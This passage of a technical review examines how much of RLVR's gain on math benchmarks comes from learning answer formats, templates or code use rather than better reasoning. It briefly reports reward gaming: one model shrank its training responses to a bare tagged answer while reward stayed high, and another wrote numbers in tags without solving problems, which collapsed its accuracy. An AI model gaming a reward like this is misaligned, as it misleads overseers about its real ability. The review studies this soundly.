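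Each autoencoder's feature numbering is arbitrary, so researchers can't follow a feature across checkpoints by training a separate autoencoder on each one. Du and colleagues instead trained a single autoencoder on vectors pooled from the starting model and its later checkpoints, froze it, and applied it to all 13 versions, saved every 50 steps from step 0 to step 600. They defined a feature's drift as its mean strength in the last version minus its mean strength in the first.

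About ten features accounted for most of the substantial drift. The largest drift was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, the layer studied most closely, so the change was concentrated near the model's output. RLVR strengthened features for operators, step breaks and formula delimiters, and weakened those for connecting prose and for the objects and units in a problem. Layout features also dominated the set that most closely tracked the training reward, and the strength of one feature for paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93 with the reward.

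About 86% of the strengthening had happened by step 50, the first checkpoint after the start, and most of it was in format features. Features tied to content changed later. The slopes predict this order, although the checkpoints are too far apart to show what happened within the first 50 steps. The learning rate also shrank on a cosine schedule, which would have slowed later changes, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the schedule fell to zero over the 600 steps, the first 50 had about a sixth of the total learning rate, far less than their 86% share of the strengthening.

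The autoencoder leaves about 52% of the variation in the vectors unexplained, so it misses any changes RLVR made there. The drift figures also come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. A feature for arithmetic operators is not purely about format, since a model that writes out more operations may also calculate better. Training with other algorithms shifted the features in broadly similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.42 between runs. In models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, the most strengthened features were of the same kinds, but experiments to determine what those features do were inconclusive at both sizes.

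### Does steering recover 80% of the gain?

Du and colleagues report in their abstract that steering, which means adding the strengthened features to the starting model, recovers around 80% of RLVR's performance gain. The dose is the factor by which they multiplied the features' directions before adding them to the layer-27 vector. The table gives results in per cent, with 95% intervals in brackets. The marker rate is the share of responses with an answer in the required tags or in a box.

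| Version | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Marker rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0 (2.3–10.5) | 27.5 (20.3–36.1) | 9.2 (5.2–15.7) |
| Steered, dose 5 | 7.5 (4.0–13.6) | 25.0 (18.1–33.4) | 31.7 (24.0–40.4) |
| Steered, dose 10 | 19.2 (13.1–27.1) | 33.3 (25.5–42.2) | 60.0 (51.1–68.3) |
| Steered, dose 15 | 11.7 (7.1–18.6) | 20.0 (13.8–28.0) | 46.7 (38.0–55.6) |
| Steered, dose 20 | 0.0 (0.0–3.1) | 0.8 (0.1–4.6) | 3.3 (1.3–8.3) |
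| After short RLVR | 17.5 (11.7–25.3) | 30.8 (23.3–39.6) | 53.3 (44.4–62.0) |

None of these figures gives 80%. RLVR raised strict accuracy by 12.5 points, and the best dose raised it by 14.2 points, or 113% of RLVR's gain. On lenient accuracy, the best dose's gain was 175% of RLVR's. Doses 5 and 15 recovered 20% and 53% of RLVR's gain in strict accuracy, but both scored below the starting model on lenient accuracy.

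The intervals are consistent with 120 responses per row, which is too few to estimate reliably how much of the gain steering recovers. Even with the other two scores held fixed, the interval for dose 10 is consistent with steering recovering between 65% and 177% of the strict gain. Dose 10 is also the best of four doses on the same test, which biases its score upward. RLVR raises the lenient score by four responses, from 33 correct to 37. Elsewhere in the same work, the starting model's lenient accuracy is 30.0%, or 36 out of 120, so two measurements of that model differ by three responses, almost as much as the gain that steering is supposed to recover.

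The marker rate rose by 44 points with RLVR and 51 with steering, and neither interval is close to the starting model's. The experiment shows that steering a few features by a fixed amount can make this model use the marker about as often as short RLVR does.

Steering did not reproduce arithmetic skill in the same way. Du and colleagues identified another set of features that the trained model seems to depend on for calculation. Removing them cut its lenient accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500, while removing a set of format features changed accuracy by no more than 0.8 points. But holding the calculation features active in the starting model recovered only about 6 points, whereas RLVR added about 34 in the same comparison. These features stayed active throughout a response in the trained model but faded over the course of a response in the starting model.

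### Transfer, worked examples and longer training

An answer format that fits every problem should carry over to problems from another source. Du and colleagues used GRPO to train separate models on different datasets, then tested each model on both GSM8K and MATH-500. The table shows the change from the starting model in percentage points.

| Training problems | GSM8K, strict | GSM8K, lenient | MATH-500, strict | MATH-500, lenient |
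|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +23 | +5 | +13 | +3 |
| MATH | +14 | +8 | +6 | −1 |
| Harder MATH problems | +12 | +5 | +9 | +4 |
| GSM8K and MATH | +23 | +10 | +12 | −1 |

Training on GSM8K raised the strict score on MATH-500 by 13 points and the lenient score by 3, and Du and colleagues conclude that mainly format transfers. The evidence for this is weaker in the other direction, because training on MATH raised the lenient score on GSM8K by 8 points, more than half of the 14-point strict gain. Du and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these changes, and most of the lenient changes would be too small to trust with samples like those in the steering test.

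Worked examples in a few-shot prompt also show a model where to put its answer. On GSM8K, they raised the starting model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the trained model reached without examples. On MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4% without examples. For GSM8K, the examples recovered 97% of the gain from training, compared with 36% for MATH-500. The 36% estimate may be too low, because the examples lowered the trained model's MATH-500 score from 61.4% to 45.0%, nearly the same as the starting model's score with examples. Something about the examples seems to have held both models back on the harder problems, and if so, 45.2% underestimates what the starting model could do.

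Du and colleagues traced the short run's early plateau to the shrinking learning rate, not to a limit of the model. When they resumed training at a constant rate for 2,000 more steps, lenient accuracy reached 40.8%. They give 30.0% as the score at the plateau, but their table lists it for the starting model, and the marker rate beside it, 10.8%, fits only the starting model. The 10.8-point gain in accuracy therefore seems to cover the short run as well. If each score again comes from 120 responses, a simple 95% interval for the gain runs from about −1 to +23 points. The answers probably did improve, and this would be the slower learning that the simple model predicts once q is high. The marker rate rose over the same training by far more than sampling error could explain.

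The possible gain also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-Math models that already had instruction tuning showed almost no lenient gain, while the base version gained 10 to 15 points. Even in the base version, RLVR may mostly have made existing solutions more probable. On 29 GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's most probable response was wrong before RLVR and correct after it. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model before RLVR solved all 29 at least once, and a single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time.

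In one extreme case, a heavily trained model's average response to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, little more than an answer in tags, while the reward stayed high. The model still wrote solutions of normal length on GSM8K and MATH-500, so the short answers were specific to the problems it had trained on.

### Early format changes in other training runs

Developers of larger models have noticed the same sequence. *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on its 7-billion-parameter model, observes that in the first steps of reinforcement learning the base model mainly learned to adapt to the answer extractor, for example by using `\boxed{}`. The reward had no separate term for format, so the pressure to learn it must have come from the correctness check. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 37.4% to 93.6% over the whole of training, but *MiMo* does not measure how much of that rise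 came from learning the format.

Xiaomi's researchers also tried teaching the format with light fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model started higher, as expected if the early steps mostly teach format. After about 500 steps, however, it fell behind the model trained directly from the base, and it finished lower. If the early steps had taught only format, the fine-tuned model should have finished at least level. Either the fine-tuning did some harm, perhaps by narrowing the range of solutions the model tried, or the base model learned more than format in the early steps.

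In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, and a reward for correctness alone was again enough to teach the format. The share of responses in the required format rose quickly at the start of training. The prompt template specified the tags and opened the first one, so many responses were well formed before any training, and q was never close to zero. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, reports that the share levelled off at about 60 steps, but wrongly attributes the result to a format reward.

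Early training also fixes problems unrelated to the answer marker. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) divides a GRPO run into a short stage of fast gains and a long plateau. During the fast stage, responses with no box or several boxes became much rarer, as did garbled or repetitive text and responses that mixed languages. A response that gets stuck repeating itself may never reach an answer, so some of the early gain in such a run probably comes from more responses containing an answer.

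*Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) provides more indirect evidence. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In most runs the format reward reached a turning point, where it peaked or became unstable, and responses were often shortest around the same step. The accuracy reward had no corresponding turning point. The best checkpoint on the test problems came just before or near the turning point in format reward. Wang and colleagues propose that LoRA works well because it quickly adapts the model to the rewarded format while preserving its existing knowledge.

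Their setup can't establish that learning the format raised accuracy. They rewarded format separately, so a model could earn that reward without its answers becoming easier to score as correct. The starting model had also already learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions and averaged 41.2% over six tests, compared with 50.6% for the best trained version. They picked that version by its test scores, and one of the tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems. The trained version solved 13 of them and the starting model solved 7. The training curves do support the claim that format is learned early, since format settled while accuracy was still drifting.

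### Where in the response the change appears

For the larger Qwen2.5-32B on competition problems, RLVR changed more than the final line of a response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared the next-token probabilities of the base model and its trained versions at each position in responses written by the trained versions. The probabilities were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for one training method and more than 98% for another. The differences were largest at the beginning of responses, shrank through the middle and grew slightly again at the end, where the authors connect them with answer formatting and stopping.

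The first words of a response can substantially affect accuracy. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a single vector that is added to a model's last layer, with all other parameters frozen. The vector mainly made openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Starting the response with such a word by hand recovered 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. This changes the form of the response without adding knowledge, but it doesn't change the answer marker, so even a lenient scorer would count its effect as a real improvement.

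*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) found that training changed a small model from outside the Qwen family mainly at the final answer. The study examined 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. At the final answer token, a probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the intermediate reasoning steps, it did little better than chance. Probes that detected planted arithmetic errors worked equally well at every checkpoint. But the first checkpoint was from step 200, so the study doesn't cover the period in which Du and colleagues saw most of the format change. Accuracy also rose by only 3.3 points across the 13 checkpoints, and a different internal state at the answer token need not mean a different format.

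Later training can also bring changes that aren't visible in the early checkpoints. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features whose scores for involvement in reasoning were indistinguishable from zero in the first few checkpoints and clearly positive by the end, and interprets them as reasoning behaviour that RLVR built from scratch. A score near zero doesn't prove that the starting model lacked the ability, since the model may have seldom used it. But learning an answer marker doesn't easily explain the slow rise of these features, because in the runs of Du and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues that learning was well under way within the first several dozen steps.

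## Training with a reward for format alone

If the early gain from RLVR comes mostly from format, a reward that never uses the answer key should produce much of that gain. Several groups have tested this with a format-only reward, which gives 1 for any answer the extractor can read, right or wrong, and 0 otherwise. They keep the prompts, training algorithm and tests the same, so only the reward differs.

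In the earlier group of eight responses, seven had a box and six were right, including the one without a box. The ordinary reward gave each boxed wrong answer an advantage of −1.29. The format-only reward gives all seven boxed responses +0.38, including the two wrong ones, and gives the correct response without a box −2.65. In the simple model with a readable-answer probability q and an accuracy u, the expected reward is q instead of qu. Its slope is q(1 − q) in the log-odds of q and zero in the log-odds of u. The model therefore predicts that format-only training teaches the marker at least as fast as ordinary RLVR and leaves accuracy among readable answers unchanged, but the second prediction fails in some of the experiments.

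### A small math model with two rewards

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* compares the two rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model with extra pretraining on mathematics. The researchers ran GRPO on 1,209 problems, mostly from competitions, with each reward in turn. The table gives accuracy in per cent on six tests, including Minerva Math, which has undergraduate science and mathematics problems.

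| Test | Before | Format-only reward | Correctness reward | Share of gain from format-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 73.6 | 77% |
| AMC 2023 | 28.1 | 45.9 | 50.6 | 79% |
| OlympiadBench | 22.2 | 29.9 | 33.6 | 68% |
| Minerva Math | 8.1 | 17.6 | 32.4 | 39% |
| AIME 2025 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 8.3 | 22% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 17.1 | 15% |
| Average | 17.6 | 28.7 | 35.9 | 61% |

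On MATH-500, the share of responses with a boxed answer rose from 60% to 94% with the format-only reward and to 100% with the correctness reward. That 6-point difference can't explain the 8.6-point accuracy gap between the two trained models, even if every additional boxed answer were correct. The format-only reward raised accuracy much less on the AIME tests, probably because the model's answers to very hard problems are usually wrong even when the grader can read them, though each test has only 30 problems.

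The researchers repeated the comparison with a single training problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, which they copied to fill every batch. The format-only reward gave 65.4% on MATH-500 and an average of 29.2%, almost the same as with 1,209 problems. The correctness reward gave 72.8% and 35.0%. The two models boxed their answers at similar rates, so the gaps of 7.4 and 5.8 points are hard to attribute to boxing.

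A correctness reward can also have much the same effect as a format-only reward. When the researchers cut the sail problem down to its last step, the cube root of 2048, training with the correctness reward gave an average of only 30.0%, 1.3 points above the format-only result on the full set of problems. The model may have had little to learn from the bare calculation except how to finish and box an answer.

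### Few unread answers, many missing ones

Before training, 40% of the model's MATH-500 responses had no boxed answer. The researchers had QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, judge whether each response contained the correct answer, boxed or not. The table shows percentages over the course of the run that rewarded correctness on the single sail problem.

| Training step | Responses with a box | Correct, rule-based scorer | Correct, judge |
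|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6 | 36.0 | 35.8 |
| 20 | 83.6 | 53.8 | 57.2 |
| 60 | 97.4 | 69.8 | 70.6 |
| 500 | 96.6 | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| 1,300 | 96.6 | 72.2 | 73.6 |
| 1,860 | 94.2 | 74.0 | 74.6 |

At step 0 the judge and the scorer disagreed on 21 of the 500 problems, or 4.2%. The judge accepted one fewer response in total, so it must have accepted 10 that the scorer rejected and rejected 11 that the scorer accepted. If the judge was right, the scorer failed to read at most 10 correct answers, or 2% of the test. Over the whole run, accuracy rose by 38.8 points according to the judge and 38.0 according to the scorer. Regrading therefore shows essentially no format gain here, unlike in the GSM8K run of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where format made up most of the gain.

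The starting model's failures were mostly missing or wrong answers. About 40% of its responses on MATH-500 ended in repetition, compared with about 20% for the 7B version and 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. When asked for the roots of a cubic equation, it copied the question, wrote "Highlight" repeatedly and never gave an answer. A response stuck in a loop can't earn the reward for a boxed answer, so format-only training makes loops less likely. The resulting gain helps users, even though the reward doesn't measure mathematical correctness.

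The researchers also removed the reward altogether and trained for 20 steps with only an entropy term, which spreads the model's next-token probabilities more evenly. MATH-500 accuracy rose from 36.0% to 63.4%, almost as high as with the format reward alone. With more steps, the output became random and accuracy fell to zero. A model stuck repeating itself gives nearly all its probability to the next repetition, so a little added randomness may have been enough to break the loop. The researchers suspected that the gain came from fixing the format, but did not test this explanation.

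The starting model's accuracy divided by its boxing rate is 36.0 / 0.60, or 60.0%. Subtracting this from the 73.6% reached with the correctness reward gives a lower bound on latent improvement of 13.6 points. The bound for the single-problem run is also 13.6 points (74.0 − 36.0 / 0.596). These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has checked the bound's assumption for this model.

The improvement is 38.8 points by the judge's scoring and 13.6 under the bound because the two treat looping responses differently. The judge scores what each response states, so a loop counts as a failure and any correct answer that later replaces it counts as a gain. The bound assumes that the looping responses would have been right as often as the boxed ones if they had finished. Up to about 25 points of the improvement could therefore come from finishing responses, and the other 13.6 need a different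 explanation.

Accuracy kept rising after the boxing rate levelled off. Between steps 60 and 1,860, the share of boxed responses fell by 3.2 points, while accuracy as scored by the judge rose by 4.0 points. That gain is only 20 problems, so chance may account for some of it, but the researchers saw similar late gains on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

### Six starting models

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, extended the comparison to larger models and other model families. Their format-only reward also required the answer to be a valid mathematical expression, which they checked with SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy in per cent. OctoThinker-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 that was trained further before the reinforcement learning, and Mathstral is a mathematics model from the Mistral family.

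| Starting model | Before | Format-only reward | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.4 | 63.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8 | 72.6 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 76.2 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 31.0 | 59.0 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 1.0 | 27.4 | 22.4 |
| Mathstral-7B | 51.4 | 52.0 | 61.8 |

The format-only reward produced 89 to 95% of the gain from the correctness reward for the three Qwen models, but only 6% for Mathstral. DeepSeek-Math did better with the format-only reward than with the correctness reward, perhaps because a model that starts at 1% accuracy almost never earns the correctness reward, while any readable answer earns the format reward.

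With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the two rewards gave nearly the same accuracy curve for about the first 15 steps, which accounted for more than 85% of the total improvement. The format-only curve then stayed almost flat up to step 100. This plateau probably explains why the format-only share for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is higher here (89%) than in the earlier experiment (77%). The earlier correctness run reached its best average at step 1,560, so it had far longer to improve after format learning stopped.

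Xin and colleagues also measured how often the 7B model's answers had a valid format, this time sampling its responses instead of always taking the most probable token. Before training, format accuracy was 87.3% and answer accuracy was 61.7%. Assuming only well-formatted answers could be marked correct, 70.7% of those answers were correct. At that rate, raising format accuracy to 96.3%, the level after format-only training, would have raised answer accuracy to 68.1%. Answer accuracy after format-only training was 70.1%, so better formatting explains most of the gain. Training with the correctness reward raised answer accuracy to 74.0%, with a slightly lower format accuracy of 95.0%.

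The same calculation gives too low a score for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in the one-problem study's larger experiment. Before training, about 60% of boxed answers were correct, so a boxing rate of 94% should give a score of 56.4%, but the format-only model scored 65.0%. Either the problems the model left unfinished before training were easier than the ones it boxed, or the training also changed how it solved problems.

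Xin and colleagues then added a length term that peaked at half the token limit. A boxed response of that length earned 2, a finished response of the same length without a readable answer earned 0, and a response that reached the limit without a readable answer earned −1. The combined reward raised the 7B model's average over three tests from 36.6% to 56.8%, compared with 53.0% for the correctness reward and 51.6% for format alone. More than half of its 3.8-point lead over the correctness reward comes from two extra problems on the 30-problem AIME 2024, so the lead is weak evidence that the length term works better than an answer key. They also tried an earlier reward that kept growing with length, and more than half of the responses reached the limit by step 54.

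None of these rewards substantially increased the share of MATH-500 problems the 7B model could solve. Given 64 attempts at each problem, it solved 94.0% before training, 94.0% after format-only training and 94.4% after training for correctness.

### Boxes or Python code?

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with five rewards, one of which gave 1 for any response with a non-empty box. After 300 steps, this format-only reward raised MATH-500 accuracy by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 for the correctness reward. Rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding responses at random raised it by 21.4. The random reward doesn't directly reward using a box but still produced a larger gain than the format-only reward, so learning to use the box can't be the only way this model improves.

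The size of the format-only gain is uncertain even within this project. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote an earlier abstract that gives 16.4 points, compared with 28.8 for the correctness reward. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a review of that draft, reproduces a caption that dates the measurement to step 150. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, by one of the co-authors, gives 19.8 points compared with 24.6. The later version shows a format-only gain of 22.0 points at step 150 in its breakdown by type of response. Across these figures, the format-only gain is between 47% and 80% of the correctness gain. Part of the spread may come from a decline late in training, since the gain fell from 22.0 points at step 150 to 13.8 by step 300. Chandak and colleagues also dispute the 49.4% starting score, and a higher one would lower all of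 these shares.

Unlike the Qwen models, Llama 3 and OLMo-2 models mostly stayed level or got worse with the format-only, wrong-answer and random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) repeated the random and wrong-answer experiments and also found gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. But OctoThinker, which is built on Llama, gained 28 points from format-only training, so this training can work outside the Qwen family. What a model has learned before RLVR seems to matter more than which family it belongs to.

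Shao and colleagues propose instead that the Qwen gains came from the model writing code more often. Before RLVR, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 responses, although it couldn't run the code and made up the output. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. After 150 steps of format-only training, 93.2% of responses contained code. The model gained 110 correct answers overall, 83 of them from 152 problems on which it switched from prose to code.

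They then directly changed how much the models used code. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% when it had to begin each response with a sentence announcing a Python solution. When they trained it with a reward for boxed responses that contained no Python, the format-only gain disappeared, but the correctness reward still raised accuracy under the same ban. The pattern was reversed in OLMo-2-7B-SFT, an instruction-tuned model that used code in 98.0% of responses and was less accurate when it did. The format-only reward lowered its accuracy, but adding the ban on Python turned the loss into a gain of 8.9 points.

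These experiments make it likely that rewarding boxed answers changed more than the model's use of boxes. However, they don't separate the effect of using code from the effect of reaching a final answer. Shao and colleagues do not report how often responses with and without code reached one, and they mention reduced repetition as another habit that training may strengthen. If prose responses more often got stuck repeating themselves, a reward for boxes would favour code simply because responses with code reached an answer more often. Banning Python also removed this model's more successful method, and the resulting loss of accuracy could have hidden a gain from better formatting.

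In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues leave the format-only figure out of the abstract and focus on clipping, the limit that GRPO places on each update. They argue that clipping can strengthen a model's existing habits even when the rewards are random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes clipped updates under random rewards as mainly changing the model's entropy. A format-only reward can change a model's behaviour without clipping because it favours some responses over others. When Xin and colleagues switched clipping off, their reward for format and length still raised the 7B model's average from 36.6% to 55.0%.

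Memorized test problems are another possible source of these gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) lists format-only rewards among those that may lead Qwen2.5 models to retrieve memorized answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. They consider the cause of the gains from uninformative rewards unresolved. But memorization is unlikely to explain all of the format-only gain. On three tests that Xin and colleagues regard as uncontaminated, the format-only reward raised the 7B model's average from 5.2% to 14.6%, compared with 16.3% for the correctness reward.

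### Format-only training as a control

Researchers also use format-only runs to check whether a new reward teaches anything beyond format. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for confidence in their own predictions, without using an answer key. For comparison, they trained the same six instruction-tuned models with a format-only reward. Except on GSM8K, they trained on the test problems, with the answers withheld. The table gives their MATH-500 results in per cent.

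| Starting model | Before | Format-only reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.6 | 53.3 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 54.8 | 55.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 74.4 | 75.6 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.2 | 77.4 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 |

The format-only gains of 0.3 to 3.9 points are far smaller than those of the 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5-Math base models, as expected for models that had already learned to follow instructions. Format-only training helped more on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, where it added 2.4 to 11.5 points. Before this training, five of the six models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options, so they probably often gave answers in the wrong form or no answer at all.

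Across all six models and five tests, the confidence reward beat the format-only reward in 25 of 30 comparisons. Prabhudesai and colleagues conclude that their models learned to reason better. The results make format alone an unlikely explanation for the gains. But a model can also score higher by looping less or by settling on a method it could already use, and training with a format-only reward may not fully reproduce either change.

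Even the small gains from format-only training may not come from learning the format. Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with random rewards, and the results were almost identical to those of the format-only run. Both runs scored 77.4% on MATH-500 and 15.6% on AIME 2024, while on GSM8K the random-reward run scored 91.0% and the format-only run 91.3%. The gains in this model, including the 4.6 points on AIME 2024, apparently didn't depend on rewarding the format.

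A format-only reward can also sharply reduce accuracy. In a small 2026 experiment on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct earned a reward for putting any answer in the requested tags. Within 100 steps, its use of the tags rose from 43.8% to 100%, while its accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%, with most of the fall in the first 20 steps. The model may have learned to write a number in tags without working out the problem, which is the quickest way to earn this reward. When correctness supplied 70% of the reward and format 30%, use of the tags rose from 39.0% to 83.8% and accuracy from 25.8% to 32.5%. The experiment used one random seed, 100 training problems and 50 test problems. It measured accuracy by the last number in each response, so text after the tags could account for part of the fall.

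This collapse limits what we can infer about ordinary RLVR from a format-only run. A high score shows that the model could reach that accuracy without feedback on its answers, so an equal gain from another reward is not evidence of better reasoning. The correctness reward may still have produced its gain in a different way. The score may understate what format can contribute if the format reward damaged the model's reasoning, as it probably did in the 0.5B model, or overstate it if the reward also stopped loops or encouraged code.

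A random-reward run helps to identify gains unrelated to format, and Gupta and Joshi and the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* both recommend uninformative rewards as controls. Grading the saved responses with a lenient scorer or a judge then separates answers that became readable from answers that are new. The published judge scores for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B cover only the correctness run, so it isn't known how many of the 29 points gained in the format-only run came from answers the model had already been stating.

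## Starting scores lowered by the prompt template and test settings

Part of the gain from format-only training may come from recovering accuracy lost to the test prompt. In one experiment, format-only training raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 65.0% on MATH-500. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model, with no extra training, scored 61.8% without a prompt template and 33.0% with one that asks for a boxed answer.

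A base model continues text, so how well it answers a question depends on what the prompt resembles. A bare question may resemble passages in its training data that are followed by worked solutions. A chat template adds an instruction and special markers that separate the speakers' turns, and these may rarely have appeared in its training data. The model may then ramble or go off topic on a problem it can solve without the template. RLVR uses the same template at every step, so the model can earn more reward just by learning to answer as well with the template as it already does without it. If researchers also use that template to test the model before and after training, the measured gain includes all of this improvement.

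### Scores under three templates

Liu and colleagues compared three ways of presenting a question. DeepSeek-AI's R1 template uses separate tags for reasoning and answer. The Qwen-Math template uses chat markers and an instruction to reason step by step and box the final answer. In the third condition, the model received only the question.

They first checked whether base models answer questions. They gave six models, with 1.5 to 685 billion parameters, 500 questions from the training set of Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response tried to answer the question or merely continued the text. Without a template, the Qwen2.5 models always tried to answer. Llama-3.1-8B and the two DeepSeek models tried to answer more often with the R1 template. A template is useful for those models because without one they often continue the text of the question instead of answering it.

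Liu and colleagues then measured the accuracy of two Qwen2.5-Math models on five tests, always taking the most probable next token and allowing up to 3,000 tokens per response. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Untrained model | Template | MATH-500 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1 | 21.2 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen-Math | 33.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | None | 61.8 | 33.1 |
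| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen-Math | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 69.0 | 38.2 |

Under the R1 template, the 7B model got none of the 500 problems right, but it solved 69% of them without a template, so a lack of mathematical ability can't explain the zero. The accuracies alone don't show whether the model wrote answers that the scorer failed to read, gave no answers, or reasoned badly. In a pilot experiment by Lyu, the prompt caused a base model to give no readable answer in 45% of its outputs, and most of the later gain came from stating an answer at all. A template that causes missing answers therefore lowers the starting score, which regrading won't detect, and fixing the missing answers will look like a lenient gain.

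Liu and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-Math does best with no template because its developers included question-and-answer pairs from chat data in its pretraining. If the developers joined each question directly to its answer, the model would have learned to follow a bare question with a solution, much as an instruction-tuned model does. This is only a hypothesis. Liu and colleagues did train a Llama model further on joined questions and answers, but to study how far reinforcement learning could then raise its score, not whether a template would lower it.

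### One end point from three starting points

Liu and colleagues next trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately with each template, using Dr. GRPO, their variant of GRPO that omits division by the standard deviation and by response length. With a suitable set of training questions, all three versions reached an average of about 40%.

The gain under a template t then splits into two parts. Write S₀(t) and S₁(t) for the scores before and after training with that template, and S₀* for the untrained model's best score under any prompt tested. Then

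S₁(t) − S₀(t) = (S₀* − S₀(t)) + (S₁(t) − S₀*).

The first term on the right is the score the starting model lost by using template t instead of its best prompt. The second is the gain from training over the starting model's score with that best prompt. In these experiments S₀* is 33.1%, the average score with no template.

| Template used in training | Before | After | Gain | Lost to the template | Gain over no template |
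|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 7.9 | about 40 | 32 | 25 | 7 |
| Qwen-Math | 24.2 | about 40 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| None | 33.1 | about 40 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Nearly four fifths of the gain under the R1 template, and more than half of the gain under the Qwen-Math template, only restores the score the model would have had without a template. Liu and colleagues say the template destroys ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds. Training also added about 7 points that changing the template alone did not.

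Like the split between format gain and lenient gain, this split divides the gain into parts but doesn't establish what caused them. It also slightly favours the starting model, because S₀* is that model's best score across several prompts on the same tests.

Liu and colleagues trained on four question sets, ranging from about 2,000 basic arithmetic and algebra problems to 57,000 varied ones. With the Qwen-Math template, the best final result came from GSM8K, whose grade-school problems are far easier than the tests. Such problems can hardly teach competition mathematics, so the training probably brought out ability that the model already had. With the R1 template, scores levelled off lower when the question set was narrow. Almost any questions should be enough to teach an answer format, so recovering from a badly matched template seems to take more than learning where to write the answer.

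### Gains that converge to an untrained score

The experiments in *Reasoning or Memorization* support the same conclusion for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the researchers repeated the training with correct, random and wrong-answer rewards, they suspected that the starting score was too low, so they tested the untrained models on MATH-500 with and without each model's official chat template. They used both greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and sampling, which chooses among likely tokens at random. The sampling scores are averages of 16 responses per problem. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

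| Model | Greedy, no template | Greedy, template | Sampled, no template | Sampled, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2 | 50.6 | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6 | 40.0 | 66.2 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6 | 38.8 | 39.6 | 38.2 |

The template lowered the two base models' scores by 20 to 28 points, but lowered the instruction-tuned Qwen models' scores by at most 1.4. This is consistent with the base models being unfamiliar with the template, because instruction tuning teaches a model to work inside its template. The instruction-tuned mathematics model also gained little from the same RLVR training.

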